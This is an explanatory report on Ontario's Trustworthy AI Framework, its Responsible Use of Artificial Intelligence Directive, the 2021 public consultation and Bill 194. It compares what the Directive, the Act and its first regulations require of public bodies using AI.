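# Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework and Responsible Use of AI Directive

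## What is the Trustworthy AI Framework, and what did the public ask for in 2021?

Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework is the provincial government's set of policies, guidance and rules for its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). It covers AI that public servants build, buy or use to make policy, run programs and deliver services. It covers private companies only as suppliers. The binding part of the Framework is the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect on December 1, 2024.

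According to *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, the Government of Ontario's main web page on the subject, the Directive applies to all ministries and provincial agencies. The staff of the ministries make up the Ontario Public Service (OPS), about 55,000 people in 2025. Provincial agencies, such as the purchasing body Supply Ontario, are not part of the ministries but are accountable to a minister. The Directive does not bind hospitals or school boards, which belong to the broader public sector along with other publicly funded bodies such as universities.

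Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, issues directives to the government's own administration and can rewrite them without a vote in the legislature, whereas only the legislature can pass or change a statute. Ontario had neither a directive nor a statute for AI in 2021. It now has both, and the statute, enacted through Bill 194 in 2024, allows AI regulations that also apply to the broader public sector.

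### From "alpha" guidance to a published Framework

The Framework grew out of the province's open data program. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021), after a public drafting event in 2019, the government posted guidance for comment in June 2020 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit files. The guidance consisted of Transparency Guidelines and Principles for Ethical Use, both labelled "alpha", a software term for a rough first version. A more finished "beta" version of the principles later appeared on a previous edition of the Government of Ontario's Framework page.

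There were six principles. In the text that the Government of Ontario posted on GitHub, still under the "alpha" label, they came to this:

- Transparent and explainable: officials should disclose their use of AI and automated decisions in plain language, and give people meaningful information about the logic of a decision and its likely consequences.
- Good and fair: designers should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life. The drafters left "good" and "fair" vague on purpose, so that designers would think about everyone a system affects.
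- Safe: designers should assess risks continually and build in safeguards, including a way for a human to take over and a way to halt the system completely.
- Accountable and responsible: someone should be answerable for a system before it goes into use, with periodic audits or peer reviews for bias and a process for redress.
- Human centric: designers should put the people a system affects first and plan for unintended outcomes, up to removing the algorithm altogether.
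- Sensible and appropriate: developers should take account of the particular sector, of environmental and social side effects and of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and should consult experts in both technology and ethics.

None of this was mandatory, but the government encouraged readers to adopt as much of it as they could and to send comments.

It then opened a consultation on a fuller Framework, from May 7 to June 4, 2021, and built its next Open Government Partnership plan around the same subject. The Partnership is an international organization whose members publish reform plans drawn up with civil society groups, and Ontario joined it in 2016. The plan, which the province submitted on September 7, 2021, held two commitments. One, the Open Government Partnership's *People Focused Refinement of Ontario's Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms Inventory*, was to improve the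 public list of government algorithms through user research. The other, the Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario's Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, had four milestones:

- publish the beta principles on GitHub, by October 2022;
- amend existing governance rules to embed the AI guidance where appropriate, by December 2021;
- hold a further public consultation to work out how to put the guidance into practice, between November 2021 and January 2022;
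- produce an adoption plan with products, goals and expectations, by April 2022.

It is only partly clear whether the province met them. It published the beta principles, at least on its website. The Directive built AI rules into government operations, but it came three years after the December 2021 deadline and was a new instrument. There is little evidence about the winter consultation or the adoption plan. The Open Government Partnership lists its inception report on the commitment, an early outside review, as not available. Its *Ontario, Canada* page still described the province in 2026 as "currently implementing" both commitments, about four years after the plan containing them expired.

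The Framework also ran late. Reevely (2021), in *To set rules for AI in government*, reported in September that the associate minister for digital government was due to deliver rules that fall. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) says the Framework was published in September 2023. At that point it was more an approach than a rulebook, because the Directive was still more than a year away. Even the 2026 version of the government's page says the Framework "will be made up of" policies, products and guidance. In January 2026, Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence* was still calling it a "years-long effort to create an official AI framework".

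### Three draft commitments and a survey

The government put three draft commitments to the public in 2021. "No AI in secret" meant that people would know how, when and why the government used algorithms, and could contest a decision if an error occurred. "AI use Ontarians can trust" meant assessing risks and setting up safeguards before using a system. "AI that serves all Ontarians" meant that AI would not reinforce discrimination or expand harmful surveillance, that people would have clear ways to challenge outcomes, and that anyone who preferred an alternative process could have one.

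Under each commitment the government listed three possible actions and asked respondents to rank them. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* page gives the results in this order:

| Commitment | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address bias created by AI, such as rights to plain language, to contest and to opt out | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine or when an algorithm makes a decision about them | Explain how Ontario collects data for use in algorithms |
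| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk, and check whether they need audits or human oversight | Recommend updates to rules, laws and guidance, including whether to regulate by level of risk | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organizations to mitigate potential harms, for example through rules on data sets and documentation | Assess whether to ban AI where vulnerable populations are at extremely high risk | Develop a standard for "trustworthy AI" and a process to certify vendors against it |

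These rankings do not measure public opinion. The Government of Ontario's *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset* describes the survey as "open and anonymous", so anyone who heard of it could answer, and nobody drew a representative sample. Organizations answered as well as individuals. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries, or CARL (2021), submitted a ranking but insisted that every action was necessary. The format also limited the answers, because respondents could only order three options that the government had written and could not, for example, rank a statute above a set of guidelines.

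The government also used other channels. Its action plan reports 30 participating groups, five public meetings and a panel of six outsiders that oversaw the process. The government conceded that it had failed to reach some populations.

In their comments, people also wanted a list of the tools the government used, human review on request, independent review of AI systems, and alternatives at least as good as the AI-based services.

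### What the submissions asked for

The written submissions are better evidence of what informed groups wanted than the survey is, because they include reasons and the groups did not all agree.

The legal and rights bodies broadly agreed that legislation was needed. The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, argued in *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021) that guidelines, directives and "playbooks" could supplement legal duties but not replace them, because they lack specificity and rely on voluntary compliance. The Ontario Human Rights Commission, in its *Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, asked for the Framework to be enacted in legislation and regulations. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association in effect asked for the same in its *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework*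 (2021), which treated rules and guidance as inadequate without the force of law.

The government's summary of what it heard includes unattributed passages from the Law Commission and the Human Rights Commission. The summary's only call for a statute is in the Human Rights Commission passage, not in the government's own bullet points.

The Law Commission also wanted a moratorium under which the province would not buy, operate or deploy high-risk AI until a comprehensive Framework was in place, and systems already running would not be exempt. To define "high-risk", the Commission borrowed the list in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law, which included biometric identification, eligibility for public benefits, policing and the courts. It added child welfare decisions, bail and sentencing tools, and fraud detection. Its other demands included a mandatory public register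 of AI systems and coverage of criminal justice, which the federal directive on automated decisions had left out.

In *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario asked the government to say which institutions the Framework covered and what counted as AI. The Commissioner listed AI already at work across the public sector: a Toronto hospital predicting how many patients would arrive at its emergency department, universities monitoring remote exams, and police forces exploring facial recognition. The consultation had used "algorithm" and "AI" loosely. Checking a benefit application against fixed criteria, for example, uses an algorithm but probably not an AI system.

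The Law Commission and the Human Rights Commission both wanted municipalities covered. The Law Commission noted that some of the riskiest systems outside Ontario had been found in city governments, police services and child welfare agencies. The Human Rights Commission cited an Ontario example from the Peel District School Board. A 2020 provincial review found that the board had vetted teaching applicants with an algorithm that favoured people who resembled earlier successful hires, and that appeared to screen out qualified racialized candidates. School boards belong to the broader public sector, so the Directive would not cover that algorithm today.

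The submissions also differed on what a person should be able to do about a decision. The government's draft actions linked the right to contest a decision to bias. The privacy commissioner thought this was too narrow because bad data or faulty implementation can also produce a wrong result. The commissioner wanted people to be able to challenge any inaccuracy, as well as the choice to use AI for the task at all. The commissioner also wanted accountability to become a separate commitment, with a designated official in charge and a safe channel for whistleblowers. Independent overseers would audit systems on their own initiative, so that the people harmed by systemic bias would not have to find it themselves.

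The Civil Liberties Association went furthest on individual rights. It refused to rank the draft actions because it considered all of them necessary, along with others not on the list. It asked for a legal right to object to an automated decision and have a human step in, and a separate right to opt out of automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It also wanted bans on manipulative or exploitative AI, including police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance.

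The sharpest disagreement was over when to check an AI system. The Civil Liberties Association wanted a published impact assessment to be a legal precondition for using AI, and the Law Commission wanted assessments to be mandatory and public. The Vector Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, two Toronto research bodies, advised the government to focus its resources on regular audits of systems in use, because the risks of such new technology are hard to identify in advance. In their *Response to Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), they said auditors should track several measures at once. For an AI tool in schools, these would include graduation rates and mental health as well as test scores, broken down by gender, race and language.

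They had a technical reason to be cautious about any single test of fairness. A tool generally cannot give qualified people in every group the same chance of a favourable result and also make its favourable predictions equally reliable for every group. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more in each program.

The two institutes also objected to the European list that the Law Commission wanted to borrow. The Law Commission called the list reasonable because it drew on practical experience with many systems, but the institutes said it had no basis in real-world experience. They also complained that it covered whole fields, such as education and credit, where decisions matter to individuals but don't necessarily cause large-scale harm. They preferred to start with pilots on a few well-defined, high-stakes government decisions and skip the search for an all-purpose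 definition of AI, which had caused a similar effort in New York City to fail.

An audit finds failures that appear only in use, but by then they have already affected people. An advance review can stop a bad system, but it becomes outdated once officials find new uses for the system. The privacy commissioner's proposal partly addresses these problems by requiring a new assessment whenever a system's purpose changes. The commissioner's example was facial recognition that police introduce for high-security sites and then extend to general surveillance.

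The institutes hoped for a new industry of independent certifiers to certify vendors. The Civil Liberties Association warned that standards are often too weak when written by those they will govern, and that self-certification is not enough. The Human Rights Commission wanted the government to publish data on AI and automated decisions, broken down by race, disability and the other grounds in Ontario's *Human Rights Code*. This would let outsiders check for discrimination without relying on a vendor's certificate.

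### How "challenge" became "learn more about"

In the 2021 consultation, the right to contest a decision appeared in the draft text of the "No AI in secret" commitment, in the action that respondents ranked first under that commitment, and in the problem statement for "AI that serves all Ontarians". In the Government of Ontario's *Summary* of its action plan, the responsible minister promised work on ways for the public "to understand and challenge government decisions made by AI".

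An earlier, undated version of the Framework page kept that promise in strong terms. It probably dates from before December 2024, because it still listed the beta principles and did not mention the Directive. Under the priority of AI that serves all the people of Ontario, the government wrote, "This guarantees that the right processes will be in place to challenge decisions". Under the same priority on the 2026 version of the page, the government offers processes "to learn more about decisions" in which AI played a part. Both the guarantee and the word "challenge" have been removed, and the page does not explain the change.

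A smaller edit in 2021 had gone in the same direction. The draft actions, reproduced in the Civil Liberties Association's submission, list a "right to explainability" first under "No AI in secret". The government's summary of the results lists a "right to plain language" first. Describing a system in plain language is easier than explaining why it turned down a particular person.

Learning how a decision was made can help someone use a program's existing appeal process, but neither this information nor the Directive creates an appeal process where a program has none.

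## What does the Directive require of ministries and agencies?

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* mostly governs what officials do before anyone outside government encounters an AI system. A ministry or provincial agency that wants to use AI must follow a risk management process, report the use within government and, in some cases, tell the public.

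These duties apply to each "AI use case", meaning a purposeful application of an AI system to a policy, program or service, so the same software can have several use cases. If a ministry uses a chatbot to draft news releases and later uses it to answer questions about benefits, the second use needs its own risk assessment.

### Which uses the Directive covers

The Directive covers AI from any source, including systems that a ministry buys or builds and publicly available tools such as free chatbots. It also covers services in which AI is only one feature.

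The Directive's definition of an AI system follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A system counts if it makes inferences from its input to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that uses past files to estimate whether an applicant is likely to qualify for a benefit therefore counts, unlike a simple check against fixed criteria. It counts even if a human makes the final decision, because the definition includes recommendations.

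The Directive is less clear about AI that ministries were using before December 1, 2024. Its risk process applies to ministries "seeking to use" AI, and it leaves later policies and guidance to explain how the requirements apply to older uses.

A ministry or agency can ask for an exemption from all or part of the Directive, but only in exceptional circumstances. It must first consult the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement (the Ministry), which is responsible for the Directive. It must then set out its reasons in a business case and get approval from Management Board of Cabinet. The Directive does not require anyone to publish an exemption, so the public may not know about it.

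### The six principles

The Directive has six principles:

- AI must benefit the people of Ontario.
- Its use must be justified and proportionate, starting from a problem and not from a technology, and the system must work as intended throughout its life.
- Officials must use it safely and securely and protect privacy.
- They must respect human rights and avoid discrimination.
- They must be open about its use and make "meaningful explanations of decisions" available.
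- Humans must oversee each system and answer for it, and the public must have a readily available process for raising concerns.

Deputy ministers, the public servants who run the ministries, must make sure their staff follow the principles as well as the detailed requirements. But the last two principles go further than the requirements meant to implement them. The requirements give the public a way to get information about a program's use of AI, but they don't include a duty to explain an individual decision or respond to a complaint.

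### Five steps for a hypothetical benefit tool

Suppose a ministry runs a benefit that helps low-income tenants pay for heating, and its staff are months behind on applications. It wants to buy a tool that reads each application and recommends either "approve" or "look more closely", after which a caseworker decides. The example is hypothetical, but the five steps come from the Directive.

The ministry starts by stating its objectives. It must document the problem it wants AI to solve and determine whether using AI is justified. In this case, it would describe the backlog and its causes. If most of the delay comes from missing documents, a clearer application form might help more than AI, and the project could end there.

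Next, the ministry identifies the risks. The Directive has no checklist for this, and the Auditor General of Ontario noted that it doesn't require ministries to evaluate energy use or carbon emissions. For the heating benefit, the tool might misread scanned leases, or flag people with unusual living arrangements more often than others. Caseworkers might also stop checking the tool's recommendations. The Directive's introduction warns of this last problem, automation bias, in which people favour an automated result even when other evidence contradicts it.

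The ministry then assesses those risks and sets a risk level for the tool. The published Directive has no scale for doing this, and no list of high-risk uses like the European one that the Law Commission of Ontario wanted to borrow in 2021. One official could rate the heating tool as high-risk because a wrong flag may leave a family without heat in January, while another could rate it lower because a caseworker makes every decision. Both ratings would fit the published text, although guidance for officials may narrow the choice.

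The ministry must now apply controls in proportion to the risk level. It might test the tool on old applications and compare the results for different groups of tenants. It might also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's recommendations. The Directive does not specify any controls, so a low rating could justify doing much less.

After launch, the ministry must keep monitoring the tool and updating its risk assessment. If the tool begins flagging far more applicants after the program changes its form, the ministry has to reconsider the controls.

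The program would still need two older reviews. The privacy impact assessment would examine how the program collects, uses and shares tenants' financial records. The threat risk assessment would look for security weaknesses before launch and again before any significant change.

Ministries also seem to work under more specific rules than the published ones. The Auditor General assessed a facial recognition system against three "AI Directive requirements", which were to select products trained on relevant data, select products that can describe their reasoning or confidence, and validate the output by testing it with diverse users. None of the three appears in the published Directive. They may come from the AI Playbook, a guide for public servants that explains in detail how to meet each requirement. Under the published text, a ministry could buy the heating tool even if the vendor could not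 explain its recommendations, as long as the ministry judged its other controls sufficient, but under the rules the auditors applied, it should choose a different product.

### How a project gets approved

The Directive requires the government's existing IT and digital governance bodies to validate the risk work, but it does not lay out the route. The Auditor General described the one that ministries follow:

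1. Associate deputy ministers and their chief information officers identify the need, state the expected outcomes, assess the risks and draft the AI Workbook. This is the form on which a ministry plans and explains its system.
2. The AI Executive Steering Committee, set up in December 2024, reviews the proposal. It considers the risks, the fit with the government's AI strategy, the measures of success and whether the system could expand across government. It then decides whether to endorse the project.
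3. The Information Technology Executive Leadership Council, which sets the government's overall direction on IT, gives approval.
4. The project moves into "post-endorsement tracking".

For the heating benefit, the Workbook would describe the backlog, the risk rating and the planned controls, and show how the tool complies with the six principles. The committee might ask whether the tool could also handle other benefits. Sharing the tool could save money, but an error would then affect more programs.

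When the Auditor General reported in May 2026, the Ministry had not yet established roles and responsibilities, guidelines or timelines for the tracking stage. The ministry running the benefit would still have to monitor its own tool. But if it promised the committee a monthly check of random cases and stopped after six months, nobody at the centre would have been responsible for noticing.

Everyone with a role under the Directive is a minister or works in government. Only the Chief Information Security Officer has an explicit power to block activities, and only those that pose an imminent and significant security risk. The Directive gives nobody an explicit power to stop a system that is secure but treats one group of applicants unfairly.

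### What the public gets to know

Each ministry must report its use cases, its risk management and the risks it has identified to the Ministry every year, and the Ministry then reports to Treasury Board and Management Board of Cabinet. Ministries must also work with the Ministry to publish a list of use cases, but the risk information can stay inside government. In 2021, the Law Commission and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association both wanted assessments to be published.

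Two further duties apply when members of the public interact directly with AI, as with a chatbot, or when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects a person. The Directive's own example of such a decision is eligibility for a benefit. The heating tool would qualify even though applicants never see it and a caseworker makes the decision. The ministry would have to:

- publicly disclose the use of AI as part of the program;
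- provide an accessible way for people to ask for information about it.

A sentence on the application form and a staffed phone line would probably satisfy both duties. The ministry would not have to mention AI in a refusal letter to a tenant, or explain how the tool assessed that tenant's file.

If the tool flags an application and the caseworker then refuses it, the tenant can ask how the program uses AI, but can challenge the refusal only through the appeal routes in existing legislation. Despite the 2021 demand for a right to contest, the Directive states that the right to seek information "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions".

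### How the duties of agencies differ

Provincial agencies follow the same five steps and must give the public the same notice. The main difference is that they approve their own projects.

| | Ministries | Provincial agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Steering committee, then leadership council | The agency's own process, based on risk level |
| Reporting | To the Ministry, every year | To the ministry responsible for the agency |
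| List of use cases | One list, coordinated with the Ministry | The agency publishes a list |
| Records | No separate rule in the Directive | Must keep records of risk assessments and controls |

If an agency ran the heating benefit, its executives would design the approval process and use it to judge their own tool. The Government of Ontario's *Agencies and Appointments Directive* adds some outside supervision: agencies must include AI risks in the risk assessment they send to their ministry each year, and update the ministry on high risks every quarter. This applies to agencies with governing boards and to those without, including tribunals that make binding rulings on people's rights. For agencies that only give advice, the ministry assesses the risks itself.

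### Three entries on the public list

The government published its first list on December 1, 2025, exactly a year after the Directive took effect. According to the Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS*, the page for the data file, it updated the file on June 9, 2026. The updated file from the Government of Ontario held three entries:

- the OPS Generative AI Assistant, launched in May 2024, which writes and summarizes text, generates images and answers questions;
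- REGi, launched in June 2025, which finds and counts regulatory requirements in Ontario's laws;
- AI Assistant - Social Assistance, launched in December 2025, a chatbot that helps more than 10,000 social assistance staff look up policies and procedures.

All three are internal tools, and each has the same note on human oversight: "Human inputs a prompt and interprets the output." The note describes how anyone uses a chatbot and does not specify what staff must check before they rely on an answer.

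The social assistance chatbot comes closest to the heating example. It gives staff information about the rules and, according to its entry, does not assess applicants. But if a caseworker refuses someone a benefit because the chatbot misstated a rule, AI has arguably been involved in the decision. The Directive does not define "involved", so it is unclear whether the ministry has to tell people on social assistance about the chatbot.

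The list is short partly because the Government of Ontario leaves out six kinds of AI use:

- uses by agencies and the broader public sector;
- sensitive uses, where experts such as lawyers or security staff have documented a legal, security, law enforcement, confidentiality, privacy or commercial reason for withholding them, in line with freedom of information law;
- systems deployed in an emergency, until the emergency ends;
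- uses that the law forbids the government to disclose;
- systems that are "not adaptive or autonomous" and follow set rules with predictable results;
- systems still in planning or design.

Most of these are reasonable, but the Directive doesn't list any of them as exceptions to the duty to publish. The one about adaptive or autonomous systems could cause trouble, because the Directive defines AI by its ability to make inferences and doesn't mention adaptiveness or autonomy. Suppose the heating tool used a scoring formula that its vendor had derived from old applications and then stopped updating. The Directive would cover the tool because it would still make inferences, but an official could argue that it follows set rules and leave it off the list.

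The Auditor General's report lists six key AI systems as of September 2025, with their actual or planned launch dates, which makes a partial check possible.

| System | Launch date given in the audit | In the June 2026 file? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | May 2024 | Yes, apparently as the OPS Generative AI Assistant |
| REGi | June 2025 | Yes |
| Copilot M365 | Pilot in October 2024, wide release in December 2025 | No |
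| Cyber Control Tower | December 2025 | No |
| Document Verification Service | Not announced | No |
| Position Information Questionnaire | October 2026 | No |

The match for Copilot Chat is inferred from its launch date and description because the names in the file do not identify vendors. The Position Information Questionnaire, which summarizes staff survey responses, was not due until after the June update, and the Document Verification Service, which checks people's identities online, had no announced date. The absence of both tools from the file is consistent with the published exclusions.

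The other two are harder to explain. Copilot M365 works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, and 500 staff had it during the pilot. Global News' *Ontario Public Service has highest Copilot use in Canada* (2025) quotes the responsible minister as saying that "several hundred people" were already using a more advanced program, probably this one. Cyber Control Tower is a chatbot that answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions. If both launched on time, they should have been running for about six months by June 2026. They may have been late, the government may count Copilot M365 as part of the Generative AI Assistant, or officials may have withheld Cyber Control Tower for security reasons. The file does not show how many uses the government has withheld or on what grounds, so readers cannot tell whether a missing project was delayed or withheld.

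In an older section of its data catalogue, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, the Government of Ontario promised to provide a technical description of every AI asset it posted, along with the potential impacts on Ontarians and the internal policies governing use. The new list has a column for AI capabilities but none for impacts or policies. The older page also included an entry for Predictive Digital Soil Mapping, which is missing from the new list. Older systems may be missing because the new file's stated date range begins on January 1, 2024.

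The Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, the main page for the list, gives the update schedule as "Biannually". The gap between the first two versions suggests that this means twice a year. The latest known version is the June file, so the next would be due in December 2026.

### The first two-year review

The associate deputy minister for policy, archives and data must review the Directive and its supporting material at least every two years. The first review was therefore due around December 1, 2026.

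The government does not appear to have announced a review. The published Directive showed no amendments in April 2026, and neither the Government of Ontario's Framework page in July nor its *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* in August mentioned a review. This is weak evidence, since all three pages predate the deadline. The Directive also does not require the government to consult anyone or publish the results, so officials could have finished a review without announcing it.

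The reviewers could draw on the audit and on the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026), a comparison that the commission and the privacy commissioner sent to the head of the public service in January. The associate deputy minister can recommend changes to the Directive, but Treasury Board and Management Board of Cabinet must approve them.

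## How does the Directive relate to Bill 194?

The Directive and Bill 194 don't depend on each other. The bill received royal assent on November 25, 2024, six days before the Directive took effect (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*). It lets the cabinet make AI regulations for many bodies that the Directive doesn't cover, including municipalities, hospitals and school boards. The cabinet doesn't appear to have made any yet, so for now only the Directive imposes AI-specific duties.

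Todd McCarthy, then the minister responsible for it, introduced Bill 194 on May 13, 2024. According to a committee transcript from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024), members debated the bill's general purpose from May 28 to October 22, with a summer recess in between. A committee heard witnesses on November 14 and 15 and set a deadline of November 19 for amendments, and the bill became law on November 25. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (the Act), which is Schedule 1 of the bill, into force on January 29, 2025.

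### The AI sections of the Act

Sections 5 to 8 of the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) deal with AI. The definition of an AI system follows the same international model as the Directive's. Under sections 5 and 6, a public body could have to:

- give the public information about its use of an AI system;
- set up an accountability framework, which might cover who is responsible for the system and what records they keep;
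- take steps to manage the risks;
- meet specific requirements, such as using the system only for stated purposes;
- avoid prohibited uses;
- have a person oversee the system and provide further information about its use.

Section 7 lets the cabinet fill in the details by regulation, and section 8 lets the minister set technical standards the same way.

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They apply only to "prescribed" bodies, meaning those named in a regulation, and the duties in sections 5 and 6 apply only in circumstances that are also prescribed.

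Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients on a waiting list to call first. Section 5 would require the hospital to publish information about the system only if a regulation named hospitals, described a circumstance that includes waiting lists and set out what to publish. Section 5 also forbids only the uses of AI that a regulation forbids, so the Act does not ban any use by itself.

McCarthy made the bill sound stronger than this when he opened the debate. He told members that the measures would require public sector organizations to inform people whenever they were interacting with AI (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, May 28, 2024), but that depends on a later regulation. He also promised that the regulations would include "strict adherence" to the Trustworthy AI Framework, but sections 1 to 16 don't mention the Framework.

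### The first regulations

The first two regulations under the Act took effect on July 1, 2026, and neither is about AI.

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) covers cyber security at universities, colleges, many public hospitals, school boards and children's aid societies. Each must appoint a senior contact person, assess its cyber security every two years and report critical incidents to the Ministry within 72 hours of confirming them.

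The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) requires school boards to give written notice when they share pupils' personal information with the owner of an outside software application. The notice goes to a parent or guardian if the pupil is under 16, and to the pupil at 16 or 17. *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Hicks Morley, noted that the Act would have allowed similar rules for children's aid societies, but the regulation leaves them out.

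Both regulations can still affect AI indirectly. If an attacker tricked a hospital's AI assistant into revealing patient records, the hospital would probably have to report a critical incident. If a school board bought an AI tutoring program, parents would learn the program's name, what information its owner receives and why, but the board would not have to tell them that the program uses AI.

The cabinet does not seem to have proposed or made an AI regulation since then. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page listed only these two regulations in July 2026. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a policy database entry dated September 9, describes the benefits the Act should bring "if regulations are approved". There has been no news of an AI proposal in the months since, although a draft could be on the province's Regulatory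 Registry without news coverage.

As of early December 2026, then, the two sets of rules compare like this:

| | The Directive | The AI sections of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Ministries and provincial agencies | Nobody yet. A regulation could name ministries, agencies, municipalities, hospitals, universities, school boards or children's aid societies |
| Source of authority | Management Board of Cabinet | The legislature, with details left to regulations by the cabinet or the minister |
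| AI duties now in force | Risk management, approval, reporting and notice to the public | None |
| Consequences of a breach | Mostly internal. Deputy ministers are responsible for compliance in ministries, and the Chief Information Security Officer can block imminent and significant security risks | No penalties, and no effect on the validity of a decision |

The Government of Ontario's page on the Act suggests that hospitals and school boards copy the Directive's principles into their own policies, but doing so is voluntary.

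### Breaches and conflicts

Even if the cabinet makes an AI regulation, sections 12 to 15 limit how much it could help someone harmed by a public body's AI.

A person suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Under section 12, nothing in the Act, its regulations or its directives establishes a private law duty of care, so a patient whom the hospital's AI wrongly moved down the waiting list could not use the Act to prove that part of the case. The section doesn't remove duties from other sources, such as those a hospital already owes its patients.

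Under section 13, failure to comply with the Act, its regulations or its directives does not affect the validity of "any policy, Act, regulation, directive, instrument or decision". For example, if a regulation banned using AI to rank patients and a hospital did so anyway, the ranking would stand unless a patient had another legal ground to challenge it, such as discrimination under the *Human Rights Code*.

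Under section 14, if the Act, its regulations or its directives conflict with any other Act or regulation, the other Act or regulation prevails. For example, a confidentiality regulation under a health statute would override a duty to disclose in the Act itself.

Section 15 is the only section of the Act that refers to Management Board of Cabinet. If a directive issued under the Act conflicts with a Management Board directive, the Management Board directive prevails. The Act lets the minister issue directives only on cyber security and on the digital technology that children's aid societies and school boards make available to children. New AI rules under the Act would therefore have to be regulations, which section 15 does not cover. A regulation would normally outrank an administrative directive such as the AI Directive, though the Act has no rule on this point. A serious conflict is unlikely,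 because the cabinet makes the regulations and one of its committees makes the Directive.

Section 15 could apply where AI and security overlap. For example, if the minister directed agencies to keep certain systems secret for security reasons, but the AI Directive required them to tell the public about those systems, the AI Directive would prevail.

### Changes to privacy law

Schedule 2 of the bill has probably had more effect on AI projects than Schedule 1, because its main duties are already in force. It amends the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which covers provincial institutions, including universities as well as ministries. As McCarthy and other members described the amendments to the legislature, they:

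- require institutions to carry out privacy impact assessments;
- require them to notify people of privacy breaches and send statistics on breaches to the privacy commissioner;
- strengthen the commissioner's powers to investigate;
- protect whistleblowers who report violations of that privacy law.

The amendments came into force in two batches, on January 29 and July 1, 2025.

The privacy impact assessment for the hypothetical heating benefit tool is now a statutory duty as well as an administrative requirement. If the vendor leaked tenants' bank records, the ministry would probably have to notify the tenants and include the breach in its statistics.

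But these rules cover personal information, and an AI system can treat people badly without leaking any. If the tool flagged large families more often for no good reason, there would be no breach to report. Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, also told the committee that the bill, as drafted, gave only people who had received a breach notice a right to complain to her office. Someone who thought a ministry was collecting too much information, or using inaccurate information, would not have that right.

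### Why leave so much to regulation?

McCarthy's reason was that AI changes quickly and the cabinet can amend a regulation without going back to the legislature. He told the committee that the government had to be "nimble and agile". Nabilah Chowdhury of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also wanted a law that could adapt to new developments without frequent amendments. So did Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, but he was talking about the cyber security sections, according to the second day's transcript (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024).

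Chris Glover, an opposition member, complained that "regulation" appeared 52 times in the bill and "transparency" only once. He said the government would make the real decisions "behind closed doors". McCarthy replied that the government would consult experts and the privacy commissioner, and he had already promised to publish proposed regulations. The Act does not require the minister or the cabinet to consult anyone, and it does not mention the commissioner.

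The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) objected that the AI provisions took up only a page and a half. They left out human rights, explanations of decisions and any guaranteed way to challenge them. The Law Commission worried that regulations might never fill these gaps, and that the public might have no say in them if they did. Its replacement wording included two of its demands from 2021, a public registry of AI systems and mandatory impact assessments. It would also have:

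- applied the main AI duties to every public sector body, with no need for a regulation to name them;
- told people when AI made or aided a decision about them, and that they could contest it;
- created an AI commissioner, independent of the government, who would publicly review the law within two years.

The Law Commission wanted the police and the courts covered, as it had in 2021. But the Act's list of public bodies, taken mostly from Ontario's two freedom of information laws, doesn't name the police or the courts.

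Nye Thomas, the Law Commission's executive director, disagreed that AI was too new for detailed legislation. He told the committee that other governments had been through years of trial and error and that Ontario could learn from their mistakes.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario took a more moderate position. Its *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) accepted that regulations could hold technical rules, but argued that basic principles belonged in the statute. It proposed a purpose clause, which would guide how courts and officials read the rest of the Act. The bill's preamble mentioned privacy, but a preamble does not have the force of law. Teresa Scassa, a professor at the University of Ottawa, had proposed a similar clause requiring public bodies' AI to be transparent and accountable and to respect privacy and human rights.

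The commissioner's other main complaint was about enforcement. Her submission called the bill a "self-governing model" because the government would write the rules and oversee compliance, with no consequences for breaking them. At the hearing, Kosseim asked for the statute itself to ban some uses of AI. Her examples, which drew on the European Union's AI law, included scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial recognition databases from indiscriminately scraped images, and predicting crime from someone's personality alone.

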